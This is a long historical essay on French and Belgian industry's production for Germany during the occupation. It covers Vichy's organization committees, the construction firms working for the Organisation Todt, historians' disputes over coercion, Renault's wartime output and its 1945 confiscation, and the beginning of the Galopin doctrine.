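Bargaining under the policy was difficult from the start because large companies did not wait for instructions. By the summer of 1940, many were in touch with German authorities and firms. Some had responded to a German approach, while others had made the first contact themselves, sometimes by reviving prewar business ties. *Produire pour le Reich* (Radtke-Delacor, 2001) dates the systematic exploitation of French resources only from that autumn, after these contacts had begun.

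French firms and German buyers often agreed on a contract and then both pressed the ministry to approve it. By then the ministry had almost nothing to bargain with, because Germany had already arranged to buy the goods and a refusal would anger the Germans and take work from a French factory.

Lemmes judges the overall results of state collaboration "rather meagre" for Vichy. The committees were not solely responsible, because Hitler had no wish to treat France as a partner and Germany had other ways to get what it wanted. Industrial output became more valuable to Vichy in negotiations after November 1942, when it had lost most of its other bargaining power. In September 1943 Jean Bichelonne, by then minister of industrial production, used it to obtain a real concession, an agreement that exempted workers in certain factories from deportation to Germany. But Vichy no longer expected a place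 in a German-led Europe and was bargaining to limit a new German demand.

### The aircraft programme

The aircraft industry comes closest to showing how the policy would have worked if the state had kept control. In most industries, firms made private arrangements with the Germans, but the French Air Ministry, with its military officers and engineers, insisted on negotiating production itself. *Working for the enemy*, a conference paper on the aircraft companies, describes the ministry's argument that the work would preserve a French air force and a key modern industry, so the state had to supervise it in the public interest. Business leaders from both state-owned and private companies took part, except for two major Jewish figures, whom the French authorities imprisoned.

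The paper states that all 4,142 aircraft and 12,456 engines built between July 1940 and August 1944 went to Germany. d'Abzac-Epezy gives the same totals for production but does not say that every machine went to a German buyer, so the production figures are firmer than the claim that Germany received everything. Neither total includes repair and maintenance, an essential part of the industry's work. The industry built three engines for every aircraft, more than a fleet of light planes would normally need, so factories presumably delivered many engines separately or as spares.

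State control did not modernize the assembly lines as hoped. They turned out light transport and liaison aircraft whose technology predated the war, and *Working for the enemy* calls the ministry's public-interest argument an illusion in this respect. Design work did better. The ministry moved the design offices of five state-owned companies to Cannes, in the unoccupied zone, where engineers developed new processes and prototypes while the armistice commission monitored them. It also paid for experiments in Lyon with a few French rockets. The French managed to hide this work, but German V-2s soon outclassed the rockets.

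The ministry could negotiate for the whole aircraft industry but had little say in what the industry built. Private deals weakened Vichy in other industries, but in this one the main problem was that Germany was the most important customer and wanted simple, proven aircraft.

### Whose committees were they?

Many people in France at the time thought big business had taken over the committees. Pétain's papers contain dozens of letters of complaint, and in a broadcast of 12 August 1941 he promised small industry and craftsmen a larger place in them. A seat on a committee gave a manufacturer a say in dividing materials among his competitors, and it could lead to power in the government. Pierre Pucheu, who headed the committee for office machinery, became minister of industrial production in 1941, and François Lehideux, of the car industry's committee, succeeded him that July.

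Lemmes agrees that representatives of large firms often dominated the committees and that Vichy was too weak to control business as it wished. But he points to newer research in which medium-sized firms play an important role, especially in the many trades where no small group of companies was in control. France had some 3.5 million businesses in 1938, counting shopkeepers and tradesmen.

The complaint that large firms dominated the committees is too simple in the case of steel. The four original members of the steel committee came from some of the largest firms, but the three largest, de Wendel, Schneider and Nord, had no seat. Brunet describes the men who ran the committees as a new group of technocratic managers. They could still favour large producers, since they had worked for them.

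Membership lists alone are not enough to establish whether big firms ran the system for their own benefit. That would require comparing what large and small firms received with what they needed. Even if large firms fared better, the reason would be unclear, because German buyers wanted large, fast deliveries, and a committee that followed German priorities would have sent more steel to big plants with or without favouritism. It is safest to conclude that large firms had the advantage in concentrated industries, without extending this to all the committees.

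### After the Liberation

The Resistance at first expected to abolish the committees along with the rest of Vichy's legislation. In North Africa, which the Allies had freed, General Henri Giraud repealed the law that established them in May 1943. But Jean Monnet, later the architect of French postwar planning, thought the committees would be useful in a country with severe shortages, and so did Pucheu, then a prisoner of the Free French in Algeria. Charles de Gaulle decided in early 1944 to keep them, and ordinances that year kept them in place provisionally.

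The organization committees formally ended in 1946. According to *From Organisation Committees to Monnet's Modernisation Commissions*, a Communist minister began the abolition, but it weakened the trade unions and gave more power to employers' associations. Monnet meanwhile set up Modernisation Commissions to carry out his economic plan, and these took over many of the committees' functions and much of their staff and structure.

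This continuity complicates Brunet's argument that Vichy created the committees largely for collaboration. Governments with no German customers also found them useful, which suggests that shortages alone gave the state a reason to want them. OCRPI, which rationed industrial materials, lasted even longer, closing on 1 April 1949 according to the Archives nationales.

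## How far French firms were forced: pressure, choice and the historians' dispute

Many managers who came before purge commissions after the war said the Germans had left them no choice. Rationing partly supports this defence, since a factory without German orders risked a smaller share of coal and steel. Historians have argued since the 1990s about whether firms took the contracts under any harsher pressure than this.

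### What the Germans could do to an unwilling firm

Lemmes lists most of the sanctions open to the German authorities. In rising order of severity, they could:

1. Withhold raw materials. This pressure was constant, because German officials could veto allocations to any industry.
2. Requisition machines and stocks. Mass seizures ended after the first weeks of the occupation. Smaller ones went on until 1944 and served mainly as a warning to other owners.
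3. Remove workers. Germany drafted French labour on a large scale from 1942, so it is often unclear whether a firm lost men as a punishment or simply because Germany wanted them.
4. Fine the firm or close it. Lemmes gives no number for either.
5. Place a Verwalter, an administrator, over the firm. This measure is not on Lemmes's list, and he mentions no case of it in construction.
6. Arrest the owner or manager. Lemmes does not say how often this happened, but he calls the deportation of managers to prisons or camps in Germany extremely rare.

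Even an exact count of arrests would not show how far firms were forced. Few arrests could mean that managers were too frightened to refuse, or that they were so willing that nobody needed to threaten them. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of what happened to firms that did refuse, and the construction industry provides several examples.

### How builders came to work for the Germans

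Construction made up as much as half of the work that French industry did for Germany. Building firms worked for the German army, navy and air force and, increasingly, for the Organisation Todt (OT), whose projects included the Atlantic Wall and launching sites for flying bombs and rockets.

Lemmes estimates that at least 1,000 to 1,500 French companies worked on German sites. At least 500 German builders worked for the Organisation Todt (OT) in France, alongside at least as many French ones, and the armed forces employed about as many firms as OT did. He does not simply add these numbers, because some large companies worked for both. British wartime intelligence arrived at the same range. Most of these firms came from public works, a branch of about 3,000 companies, so perhaps a third to a half of the branch had German work.

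The count depends on which firms are considered French. In principle, the German military administration treated any firm registered in France as French, including subsidiaries of German companies and businesses founded by Germans and Italians. Alexander Carroux, an engineer from Mannheim, came to Paris in February 1942 as an agent for German makers of building materials. He supplied OT and the German navy, and in 1943 he and a partner set up a construction firm to work for OT. Louis Gaertner's Compagnie française de bâtiment et de travaux publics (CFBTP), founded only in 1939, did more German work than any other French builder. He then started a second company in Nuremberg because German firms got better terms under tax and social legislation.

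French firms got German work in four ways, one of which was through existing contacts. Large companies often dealt directly with German builders they already knew. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, which let Germany pay reparations for the First World War in kind, French and German companies had formed consortia for projects in France and its colonies. Many of these partnerships revived after 1940. Lemmes assumes that resuming an old partnership made French managers less reluctant to do business with the occupier.

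The German side usually made the first move, but not always. In the spring of 1941 the Société de Construction des Batignolles asked a former partner, Dyckerhoff & Widmann, for help in winding up its business in Yugoslavia, which Germany had just conquered and broken up. The German company hoped to use this to reduce competition abroad after the war, and it was to take 30 percent of Batignolles' capital. Then the new Croatian state opened the liquidation itself, Batignolles lost interest, and the plan went no further. A large French firm could evidently still drop a German proposal that no longer suited it.

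Other builders had less say. When the German navy took over port works already under way, as at Brest, it often took over the contractors too. In August and September 1942 the Germans began to enlist firms systematically. The organization committee for construction listed the suitable public works companies in the occupied zone after the Germans guaranteed not to requisition the firms or their staff for work in Germany. The southern zone followed in the spring of 1943. Small businesses more often made contact with a local OT office or German builder, and either side might make the approach. Some founders, such as those of Bonneau in Bordeaux and Cavazzoni et Prigent in Brittany, set up their firms because they already had such connections.

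Leaving was harder but possible, as some firms that did a good deal of German work in 1940 and 1941 took no part in the Atlantic Wall. But French sites were closing, and the allocation of labour and materials grew more restrictive. A firm that stopped also risked losing equipment it would need for postwar reconstruction. In February 1944 the Organisation Todt ruled that it would assign subcontractors to the main contractors itself.

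OT also came to depend on French firms. At first it preferred German contractors, partly for security reasons, and French firms mostly worked under them. As the German contractors ran short of capacity, OT signed more contracts directly with French firms, which could improve their bargaining position. French subcontractors complained that German contractors kept most of the profit and paid late. Yet some German contractors tried to stop the authorities from taking their subcontractors' workers, since contractor and subcontractor both needed to finish on time to win the next order.

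### Sainrapt et Brice, Fougerolle and Hersent

In 1942 Sainrapt et Brice, the usual example of a willing collaborator, was working at Le Tréport on the Channel coast as a subcontractor of the German builder Julius Berger. According to Lemmes, the firm wanted more than this subordinate role. Between 1942 and 1944 it had several sites in Germany. It twice signed partnership contracts with Hochtief, one of Germany's largest builders, while most other French builders that went to Germany only hired out labour. One Paris company, for example, decided in December 1942 to send 200 workers to a German consortium building locks on the Danube.

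German work made up 36 percent of turnover at Grands Travaux de Marseille (GTM), the largest French public works company in 1939, and 40 percent at Sainrapt et Brice. Dominique Barjot and Bruno Jégou give these figures in a volume edited by Joly (2005), *Les Archives des entreprises sous l'Occupation*. They also reproduce a list of the builders with the most German work, published in 1947 by the construction federation of the CGT, a trade union confederation. CFBTP is first with 525 million francs, followed by Drouard Frères with 495 million. Sainrapt et Brice had 270 million and GTM 231 million. The union was not neutral, and called the employers modern feudal lords in the title of its study. But Drouard's high ranking is consistent with Lemmes's independent finding that Francis Drouard directed an office that was supposed to defend French contractors in their dealings with OT but mainly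 passed on OT's demands.

The firms differed much more in how fast they grew. CFBTP's average yearly turnover was 26.5 times its 1939 level, while Sainrapt et Brice's was up 25 percent. Lemmes calls Sainrapt et Brice's expansion impressive. But Barjot and Jégou point out that construction prices rose 4.4-fold between 1939 and 1945, so a 25 percent rise in francs probably meant that the firm was building less than before the war. Few of its papers from before 1954 survive, which Barjot and Jégou link to its trial for collaboration, so historians must reconstruct its motives partly from court records.

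Société Anonyme Hersent, France's second-largest public works group in 1939, and Fougerolle took no significant volume of German orders. Both survived, but with much less work. André Borie, who oversaw construction for the French government in 1939 and 1940, also refused to work for the Germans. *André Borie (1889-1971)* describes him as again a leading figure in the trade after the Liberation.

These cases disprove the claim that every builder who refused faced ruin. Lemmes also finds that a firm could reject a German company's offer without sanction. But his examples, Campenon Bernard and Sainrapt et Brice, had skills the Germans valued and were doing other German work at the time. Turning down one contract was safer for them than turning down all of them was for an outsider. Declining another company's offer was also easier than defying the German navy when a firm's cranes were on the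 navy's site.

A firm's size also affected how much choice it had. Borie had won the contract for a dam at Saint-Étienne-Cantalès before the occupation, and GTM had work at the Génissiat dam and in Africa. A small builder on the Breton coast might have had no customer except OT. Firms that refused and then failed also left fewer traces, so the known refusals probably make refusing look safer than it was.

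A few tolerated refusals do not show that the whole trade could have refused. The Germans could leave Hersent alone because so many other builders had accepted. If most had followed Hersent's example, the authorities would have had good reason to use the sanctions they seldom needed. The refusals are therefore better evidence of the choices open to a single large firm than of those open to the industry.

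### Lacroix-Riz and her critics

Lacroix-Riz makes the case for eager collaboration in *Les élites françaises et la collaboration économique*, an article that a journal rejected in 1995, a year after she submitted it. She argues that bankers and industrialists sought German business from the summer of 1940 without any push from Vichy. She accepts that the defeat opened a period of coercion and plunder. But she writes that accused managers pleaded coercion after the war in almost interchangeable defence statements, whereas she often finds no sign of it in the documents of 1940 and 1941. Instead, she finds Vichy officials trying to hold back a flood of direct deals between French and German firms.

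She ranks these deals by how lasting they were. The simplest were supply contracts. Some firms went further and sold French assets elsewhere in occupied Europe, and the most committed founded joint companies with German capital. In the chemical industry, Kuhlmann, Rhône-Poulenc and Ugine set up such companies early on with the German group IG Farben or its subsidiaries. Péchiney was clearly reluctant, though Lacroix-Riz stresses that it too produced for the German war effort.

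Her main source is the files of the Commission nationale interprofessionnelle d'épuration (CNIE), the commission that examined firms for collaboration after the war. She checks them against the minutes of the French delegation to the armistice commission at Wiesbaden and, for 1943 onwards, against police and interior ministry papers. Lacroix-Riz later made the case at book length in *Industriels et banquiers français sous l'Occupation*, which her publisher says is based almost entirely on original French and German archives. Perrault, an admirer, writes in *Quand une défaite compte autant de parrains* that even her detractors concede her diligence in the archives.

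Critics reproached her for not using the companies' own archives. She replied that these were closed, and that employers had systematically destroyed or removed their papers at the Liberation. The business historian Patrick Fridenson asked why anyone would keep archives closed after emptying them. Joly repeats his question and shows that many company records survive, and that a persistent researcher can often gain access by winning the managers' trust. He admits that a historian who owes access to a favour may censor himself to avoid offending the managers, or may be unable to publish what displeases them, and that other scholars may never get to check the documents.

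The argument that firms were constrained, which includes Marcot's idea of "forced adaptation", starts from the shortages. The studies of the unoccupied zone edited by Joly describe managers preoccupied with getting through the next few months. Barjot (1992) concludes in *L'industrie française des travaux publics (1940-1945)* that builders behaved much like most other French people, with few true collaborators and few real resisters. Barjot knows the builders' papers well, including board minutes and accounts. These papers are good evidence of what a firm built and earned, but directors had reason to be careful about what they put in the minutes.

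Lacroix-Riz argues that such work comes close to repeating the defendants' case from 1945. She objects in particular to a proposal by Barjot and the historian Henry Rousso to study Franco-German business relations in their own right, beyond the old alternatives of collaboration and resistance. She answers that business leaders themselves spoke of collaboration in 1940, so historians who use the word are not imposing a later moral judgement.

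Philippe Burrin, who wrote a general history of France under the occupation, takes a middle position, calling the usual French attitude "accommodation". Lemmes applies the term to business. He thinks most firms cooperated because the Germans had created conditions in which cooperation seemed to serve the firms' interests, and that direct force and political conviction mattered less. Imlay (2016), in *Shades of Collaboration*, also treats car manufacturers' conduct as a matter of degree. His research on that industry draws on French police, court and ministry files and on German occupation records.

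Lemmes also read CNIE files, along with German military records, and came to a different view from Lacroix-Riz, so better archives cannot fully explain their disagreement. She concentrates on banks and large industrial companies at the start of the occupation, while he follows builders through to 1944. The CNIE files are also a skewed sample, since they cover firms that had to answer for their conduct. Lacroix-Riz's suspicion of postwar testimony also applies to some of Lemmes's evidence. He cites a court summary and a deposition, both from 1946, for the German threat to requisition Campenon Bernard's equipment at Brest.

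### Whether, how much and how

Some of the dispute disappears if one asks separately whether a firm had to work for Germany, how much it had to do, and how it had to do it.

Lacroix-Riz's argument that firms did not have to work for Germany is most convincing for large companies in 1940. French firms offered aluminium to German aircraft makers that July and signed contracts in August. Silk producers around Lyon also sought German orders in August, according to the studies that Joly edited. Lyon was in the unoccupied zone, and nobody ordered the producers to sell to Germany. But they had lost their raw silk from the Far East and their main market in Paris, and they had few other customers, so the episode supports both sides. The mineral water company Perrier is a better example of constraint. It lost the export markets that had taken 90 percent of its output before the war, and in 1943 and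 1944 it sold two-thirds of its output to Germans, which got it the power and transport it needed. Burrin's term "accommodation" covers all three cases but is too broad to explain much about any of them.

Defenders of the constraint argument find the amount of German work harder to explain in some cases. A need to survive cannot account for CFBTP's growth, and Fougerolle and Hersent got by on very little German business. The national trend supports the constraint argument better. Imlay cites Radtke-Delacor's estimates that 34 percent of French production went to Germany in the first half of 1942, 40 percent in the second half of 1943 and 45 to 50 percent in early 1944. If firms had mainly been preparing for a German-led Europe, the share should have fallen as Germany's defeat became more likely. The loss of other customers explains the rise better, although some owners presumably also wanted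 to earn what they could while German orders lasted.

Firms also delivered a larger share of German orders in 1943, when deliveries reached 70 percent of the value of the contracts, compared with just over half for the whole period from September 1940 to December 1943. These figures cast doubt on François Lehideux's postwar claim that the car industry had deliberately underproduced, but a national average cannot settle the question for a single industry. *Résistance ou collaboration de l'industrie automobile française pendant la Seconde Guerre mondiale* (Imlay and Harvey, 2015) examines the claim at Ford's French company.

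Constraint explains least about how firms carried out their work. The Germans had too few people to supervise building sites closely, so builders had some control over the pace and quality of the work and over their accounts. They could divert men and materials to French sites, or hide workers who were evading the labour draft. Lemmes finds that firms gladly used most of these opportunities, sometimes to the Germans' benefit and sometimes not. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone forced Sainrapt et Brice into its partnerships with Hochtief.

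The joint chemical companies also bear on how much choice French firms had. Péchiney's reluctance suggests that a firm could supply Germany without sharing ownership with a German group. But German companies sometimes wanted a stake, as Dyckerhoff & Widmann did in Batignolles, so historians would need to know who proposed each venture, and under what pressure, before calling it the French firm's choice. Lemmes leaves open how builders used their freedom in dealing with their own workers, some of whom were forced labourers. Those workers had more to gain or lose from it than the Germans did.

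## Renault's production for Germany and the nationalization of 1945

Renault, the largest of France's 31 vehicle makers, had less room to refuse German orders than a builder like Hersent, which could live on other work. On 26 June 1940, four days after France signed the armistice, two managers from Daimler-Benz, a German competitor, took up posts at Renault's main works in Billancourt, on the edge of Paris. For the next four years Renault mainly built trucks, most of them probably for Germany. In January 1945 the French state confiscated the company, although its owner, Louis Renault, had died before any court could try him.

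### Daimler-Benz managers at Billancourt

Wilhelm von Urach and Carl Schippert were part of a larger operation, which Lessmann (1990) describes in *Industriebeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und Frankreich während der deutschen Besatzung 1940-1944*. General Adolf von Schell, who was responsible for motor transport in Germany, borrowed experts from the German car industry, and his staff sent them into France right behind the fighting troops to get the factories running again. Citroën's commissioner had formerly represented Auto-Union in France, and Peugeot's came from Adler.

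Rules of November 1940 left the French managers in office and barred the commissioners from commercial matters. But a commissioner had to ensure that the plant filled its orders and raised output, and the firm had to keep him informed about all its business.

The German companies were also thinking about the market after the war. In September 1940 von Schell spoke to them of "capturing" the French car industry and warned them not to build up future competitors. The next month Schippert told the Daimler-Benz board that Auto-Union had inspected Peugeot's factory with a view to taking it over, and that he had intervened to protect Daimler-Benz's interests. He thought Peugeot's machine shops were hopelessly out of date, and neither company took it over. Still, French owners had some reason to fear in 1940 that a German competitor would take over their firms.

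When Germany invaded, Louis Renault, aged 63, was in the United States on a mission to ask for tanks for the French army. He came home after the armistice. He suspected François Lehideux, his niece's husband and an ambitious senior manager at the company, of using political contacts to get the top job. On 3 September Renault saw Pétain, who assured him that the government wanted him to stay head of the company. Lehideux left, and in October he became head of the car industry's organization committee.

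The two men had also quarrelled that summer over a German demand that Billancourt repair tanks. Accounts of what each was willing to concede still conflict, and both men had a stake in their own versions because they later faced accusations of collaboration. The Hague rules gave Renault firmer grounds for refusing to repair tanks than for refusing to build trucks.

In July 1940 Colonel Max Thoenissen, von Schell's chief of staff, told French carmakers that Germany did not object to peacetime production. By the end of August the Germans were allowing Renault to make only trucks. A 1990 French Senate report dates German control of the works from August, although the commissioners had already been there for two months.

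From December, von Schell's office set production programmes for the industry. Lehideux's committee helped bring in further work. In March 1941 its representatives met the German carmakers' association in Berlin to discuss moving more German orders to France. Lehideux became a minister that July and left the government in April 1942.

In November 1940 Thoenissen told German industrialists that the French carmakers had been very obliging and that there had been practically no sabotage or passive resistance. He may have exaggerated, since he was reporting on his own success, but he would have had little reason to conceal serious obstruction from people who were about to place orders in France.

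### What French carmakers delivered

Lessmann's figures for the whole industry's yearly production and deliveries to Germany come mainly from a monograph that a French commission on war damage and reparations published in 1948. The deliveries to other customers and the percentages below are calculated from his figures.

| Year | Vehicles built in France | Trucks for Germany | Cars for Germany | Other customers | German share |
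|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from July) | 12,831 | 7,615 | 2,584 | 2,632 | 79% |
| 1941 | 55,415 | 33,927 | 9,471 | 12,017 | 78% |
| 1942 | 43,006 | 35,621 | 3,336 | 4,049 | 91% |
| 1943 | 18,995 | 17,281 | 176 | 1,538 | 92% |
| 1944 (to August) | 8,109 | 7,431 | 28 | 650 | 92% |
| Whole period | 138,356 | 101,875 | 15,595 | 20,886 | 85% |

The German share of deliveries rose in 1942, even though Germany received fewer vehicles than in 1941, because deliveries to other customers fell by two-thirds.

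These trucks mattered to the German army, which was short of trucks before it invaded the Soviet Union. By the end of 1941 it had lost about 100,000 vehicles, mostly trucks, on the Eastern Front. In 1942 French deliveries equalled 44 percent of Germany's own truck production. By 1944 they had fallen to about a tenth.

For the three largest firms, Lessmann's table has only total output over the occupation, without separating German from French customers. Comparing these totals with the last year before the war gives a rough idea of how each firm fared:

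| Firm | October 1938 to September 1939 | July 1940 to August 1944 | Wartime total as a share of the prewar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault | 61,031 | 34,270 | 56% |
| Citroën | 71,249 | 37,190 | 52% |
| Peugeot | 54,443 | 27,415 | 50% |

In fifty months, each company built only about half as many vehicles as it had in that one prewar year. Renault built fewer than Citroën, and its output was not unusual for its size. However, these counts don't measure value, and a heavy truck was worth more than a small car.

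Ranking the companies by German share would require deliveries broken down by firm and customer. The industry's totals show that at least 79 percent of the three companies' combined output went to Germany, even if they built every vehicle that went to other customers. If Renault's share matched the industry average of 85 percent, it delivered about 29,000 vehicles to Germany. The true figure could be higher, because the Germans restricted Renault to trucks early on and took most of the trucks that France built. But the figure in popular accounts of more than 34,000 vehicles for the Germans seems to be nearly Renault's entire output.

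Renault had built tanks since the First World War, and during the occupation it made not only vehicles but also considerable quantities of track links for German tanks. The Germans also used its tyre plant after a heavy air raid on the Continental works in Hanover in 1943. Its aircraft subsidiary, Caudron-Renault, was among the firms that sought German orders soon after France's defeat.

Peugeot took orders for tracks and gun parts too. In March 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, gave Volkswagen technical control of the company, and Volkswagen ordered tank and aircraft components from it. By July 1944 Peugeot had not completed a significant part of any of these programmes. Sabotage may have been one reason, though its role is disputed. Lessmann reports that Renault, by contrast, did produce track links.

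### The air raids and Louis Renault's last years in charge

The Royal Air Force (RAF) bombed Billancourt on the night of 3 March 1942, causing severe damage. Ville de Paris' *Production for Germany*, a page from an exhibition on the occupied city, reproduces a French-language RAF leaflet denouncing the Renault factories for working for Germany. Allied aircraft had hit the works again by early May 1943. They also attacked Citroën and Berliet repeatedly, and in July 1943 British bombers struck Peugeot's main plant in eastern France. According to the car magazine Zwischengas, the war destroyed half of Renault's buildings.

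Despite the first raid, the industry delivered slightly more trucks to Germany in 1942 than in 1941. Deliveries fell by half in 1943. Bombing must have contributed to the fall, but so did shortages of coal, materials and labour, and the national figures don't show how much each contributed.

From late 1942 Louis Renault suffered from aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, and people close to events later described him as unable to speak or write. But he kept some control. Fridenson (2025), in *Industrial Consumers Versus Cartelized Producers*, finds that he rejected a prototype of a small aluminium car that his engineers had tested in May 1943 and mostly praised.

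In 1942 Louis Renault also used his private fortune to buy land in the main bauxite district of southern France. He wanted to produce alumina, the raw material of aluminium, without depending on the French aluminium cartel. The mine had only 18 workers in September 1943. He had tried something similar in 1919, so the purchase looks more like the continuation of an old commercial fight than a response to German demand, although Germany badly wanted French bauxite.

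### Arrest, death and confiscation

The French authorities arrested Louis Renault on 22 September 1944, about a month after the liberation of Paris, on charges of industrial collaboration. He said he had kept the factories running at Vichy's request, to keep the equipment out of German hands and save his workers from deportation. He was already seriously ill. After about two weeks in Fresnes prison, he went to a psychiatric hospital and then to a private clinic, where he died on 24 October.

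The official cause of Louis Renault's death was uraemia, a result of kidney failure. In 1956 his widow claimed that prison guards had beaten and tortured him. Nobody had performed an autopsy when he died, and the cause remains in dispute.

The government had taken over the company before Louis Renault died. On 4 October it put Pierre Lefaucheux, an engineer and Resistance leader, in charge of the works. Zwischengas points out that France had no law nationalizing them at the time. The minister of information said that the seizure was meant to get production going and was not a confiscation, and that a commission would examine the accounts and bring charges later.

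Three months later the government confiscated the company for good. The ordinance of 16 January 1945 dissolved the Société anonyme des usines Renault and transferred all its assets and liabilities to the state (Brun, 1969, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires sociales*, French Senate). A new public enterprise, the Régie nationale des usines Renault, took over the Billancourt and Le Mans factories, the design offices, steelworks and bolt plants. The property had a book value of 750 million francs of the time, which rose to more than 1.1 billion once the state had valued some industrial property that Louis Renault owned personally and the business needed.

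The Renault family held about 95 percent of the shares and received nothing for them, while the state compensated the other shareholders. This difference is strong evidence that the nationalization was meant as a punishment, because a government that only wanted to own a carmaker could have paid the Renaults as well.

The government justified the nationalization as punishment for the guilty enrichment of people who had worked for the enemy. It also gave economic reasons in the statement accompanying the ordinance, which Brun quotes. The group, it argued, supported a working-class population of more than 100,000, and the state could not leave the group's recovery to chance. The government wanted to modernize the works quickly and make them an example for the whole car industry, where it said equipment had aged before the war and the big manufacturers had been unable to cooperate. It also presented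 the reform as an answer to the wishes of the Resistance and the working class.

Most of this applied to Citroën and Peugeot as well. It explains why a government might want a large state-owned carmaker, but not why it chose Renault or took the family's shares without payment. The jurist Bernard Chenot, whom Brun cites, objected that there were countless ways to punish Louis Renault and that none required the state to sell cars. Decades later, a speaker in the National Assembly called the measure a "nationalisation sanction" (punitive nationalization) and contrasted it with the 1946 nationalization of gas and electricity, which had economic and ideological aims.

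The government could punish Renault without a verdict because it took his company by ordinance, which was how it made law while there was no elected parliament. A criminal court could no longer convict him because he had died. The government might have taken the factories as an economic measure and left the question of guilt open, but it would then have had to pay the family.

Zwischengas calls the expropriation a legal error, because Renault had died a suspect and the state never held a trial. The magazine reports that under a change in 1946 the heirs gave up their rights and did not have to pay a fine on war profits. Its claim that the state rehabilitated Louis Renault in 1949 seems doubtful, since his supporters were still asking for his rehabilitation in the 1980s. The claim may rest on a 1949 decision in favour of the plant's wartime director, which would help Renault's defenders but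 would not acquit Renault himself.

Lehideux fared much better than Louis Renault, his wife's uncle. The authorities arrested him too, but they released him in 1946, and the High Court dropped the charges in February 1949 for lack of sufficient evidence. He had negotiated for the whole car industry and served as a Vichy minister, so he had been politically closer to the centre of collaboration than Renault. A trial of Renault might have ended the same way, but the two cases differed too much to be sure.

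### Exemplary punishment or scapegoat

The headline of The National's *Nazi collaborator or scapegoat?* sums up the public argument about Louis Renault. People who consider the confiscation deserved can point to the importance of the trucks, the track links and Caudron-Renault's early search for German orders. According to The Week's *France*, a summary of press opinion, Peugeot and Michelin worked with the Resistance while the Germans controlled their factories, but Renault did not. If that is right, the companies' conduct differed in a way that production figures would not show.

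Survivors of Nazi camps have also displayed a photograph of Renault proudly showing a model car to Hitler and Göring. It was taken before the war, when a carmaker had ordinary commercial reasons to exhibit in Berlin. The photograph may be some evidence of his attitude to the German leadership, but it is not evidence of what he did under the occupation.

The best-known statements on the other side come from a newspaper article by Jolly and Saltmarsh (2011), reproduced on louisrenault.com. The website argues the family's case, so it had a reason to choose the article, but the historians quoted in the article were speaking to journalists. Monika Ostler Riess, a German scholar who worked with French and German sources, told them she had found no evidence that Renault collaborated more than his peers. She thought he was trying to save what he had built, and that the Germans would have taken the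 company if he had refused. Fridenson was more cautious, saying that it was extremely difficult to judge how far Renault was a collaborator and that Renault "ran the risk of complete dispossession" if he resisted.

The production totals support Ostler Riess on how much work Renault did for Germany, but they do not show how willingly Renault did it. Willingness is harder to judge because the German commissioners had orders to raise output whatever the owner wanted. Caudron-Renault's search for orders is better evidence of choice than the truck programme, even though the firm had idle capacity after suddenly losing its French military contracts.

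Ostler Riess's comparison also leaves open how far the other carmakers had collaborated. If all the large carmakers chose to do more for Germany than they had to, Renault was guilty too, but he was still the only one of the three biggest to lose his company. Citroën and Peugeot stayed in private hands, and even Berliet, the Lyon truck maker, ended up with its founder's family. The evidence that the state singled Renault out is fairly strong, but it is much weaker on whether he deserved a lesser penalty or none.

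Apart from his conduct, Louis Renault was an easier target because he owned nearly all of a famous company, he could no longer defend himself, and his factory had long been a centre of labour conflict. The government's appeal to the working class in its statement of reasons suggests that the labour conflict had some influence on the decision, though how much is unclear.

### The grandchildren's lawsuit

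In 2011, Louis Renault's seven grandchildren went to court in Paris to seek compensation from the state for the confiscation of the company, which had been private again since 1996. They used a then-new procedure that lets a party to a lawsuit challenge the constitutionality of a law already in force. According to History News Network's *Renault heirs fail in bid to reverse nationalisation for Nazi 'collaboration'*, they argued that the takeover had violated fundamental legal and property rights.

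This claim was narrower than a request to clear their grandfather's name. An owner can have a right to a hearing or to compensation whether or not he collaborated, so the heirs could have won without proving that Louis Renault had resisted German orders, although a victory would have helped his reputation.

In January 2012 the Paris court rejected the heirs' challenge, and in November the court of appeal also ruled against them. Both times the judges held that the civil courts had no jurisdiction over the claim, since France has separate administrative courts for most claims against the state. They therefore did not rule on whether Louis Renault had collaborated, or on whether the government had been entitled to take his company without a trial. The heirs received no compensation from the case.

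## The Galopin doctrine and Belgian industry

Unlike Louis Renault, who could say that Vichy had asked him to keep his factories running, Belgian industrialists had no government in the country to point to. They relied on a conversation in Brussels on 15 May 1940, five days into the German invasion, between two departing ministers and three bankers. The most powerful of the bankers was Alexandre Galopin, governor of the holding company Société Générale de Belgique. Nefors, in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, puts the company's share of Belgian iron and steel production at 48 percent and of the coal mines at 25 to 30 percent. *The politics of business in the economic 'Grossraum'* gives an estimate of 60 to 70 percent for zinc smelting. German officials called Galopin the uncrowned king of Belgium. His policy for firms under occupation became known as the Galopin doctrine, or the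 politics of production.

### What the ministers asked of the bankers

Foreign minister Paul-Henri Spaak and finance minister Camille Gutt met Galopin, Max-Léo Gérard of the Banque de Bruxelles and Fernand Collin of the Kredietbank. No minutes have been found. Verhoeyen (1978), in *Enkele beschouwingen rond de houding van de Belgische industrielen*, compares the participants' later accounts. The participants agreed that the ministers wanted the bankers to keep paying civil servants and to act as a "moral guide" to the country, but disagreed about whether anyone had mentioned industrial work.

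Collin recalled Spaak saying that the ministers were entrusting Belgium to the bankers. Spaak told parliament in 1946 that the ministers had only expressed confidence in the bankers. According to a note by Gérard dated 30 June 1940, the bankers vouched for whatever work might seem indispensable under German rule. The note is the closest thing to a contemporary record, but it became public only after the war, when industrialists facing prosecution needed such a document. The government had just as strong a motive to deny this account, and in November 1944 it declared that the question of work had never come up.

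Verhoeyen leans towards the bankers' account, at least in accepting that there was some general instruction. In October 1944 Spaak and Gutt summoned Gérard, Collin and Galopin's successor, who reported on how they had carried out their mission. Verhoeyen thinks this looks like agents reporting to the people who had appointed them.

Even by the bankers' account, the ministers set no limit on quantities, did not say which goods were too military, and named no condition under which firms should stop. At least one industrialist, Baron Paul de Launoit, head of the country's second-largest industrial and financial group, had apparently written to the prime minister in October 1939 to ask which businesses should keep working under an occupation. He proposed the coal mines, the utilities, the banks and the railways, but not his own steelworks, and wanted guidelines for industries that would have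 to deal with the enemy.

### The rule and the memory of 1914–1918

Galopin gathered a committee of bankers and industrialists that met irregularly and had no legal powers. Its authority came from the companies its members ran. In July 1940 he wrote a memorandum on whether Belgium should resume industrial production, and how far. Together with the committee's other early papers, it yields a rule with a purpose and several limits:

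- Firms should work for Germany to pay for imported food, to keep Belgian workers from being deported, and to preserve the country's plant.
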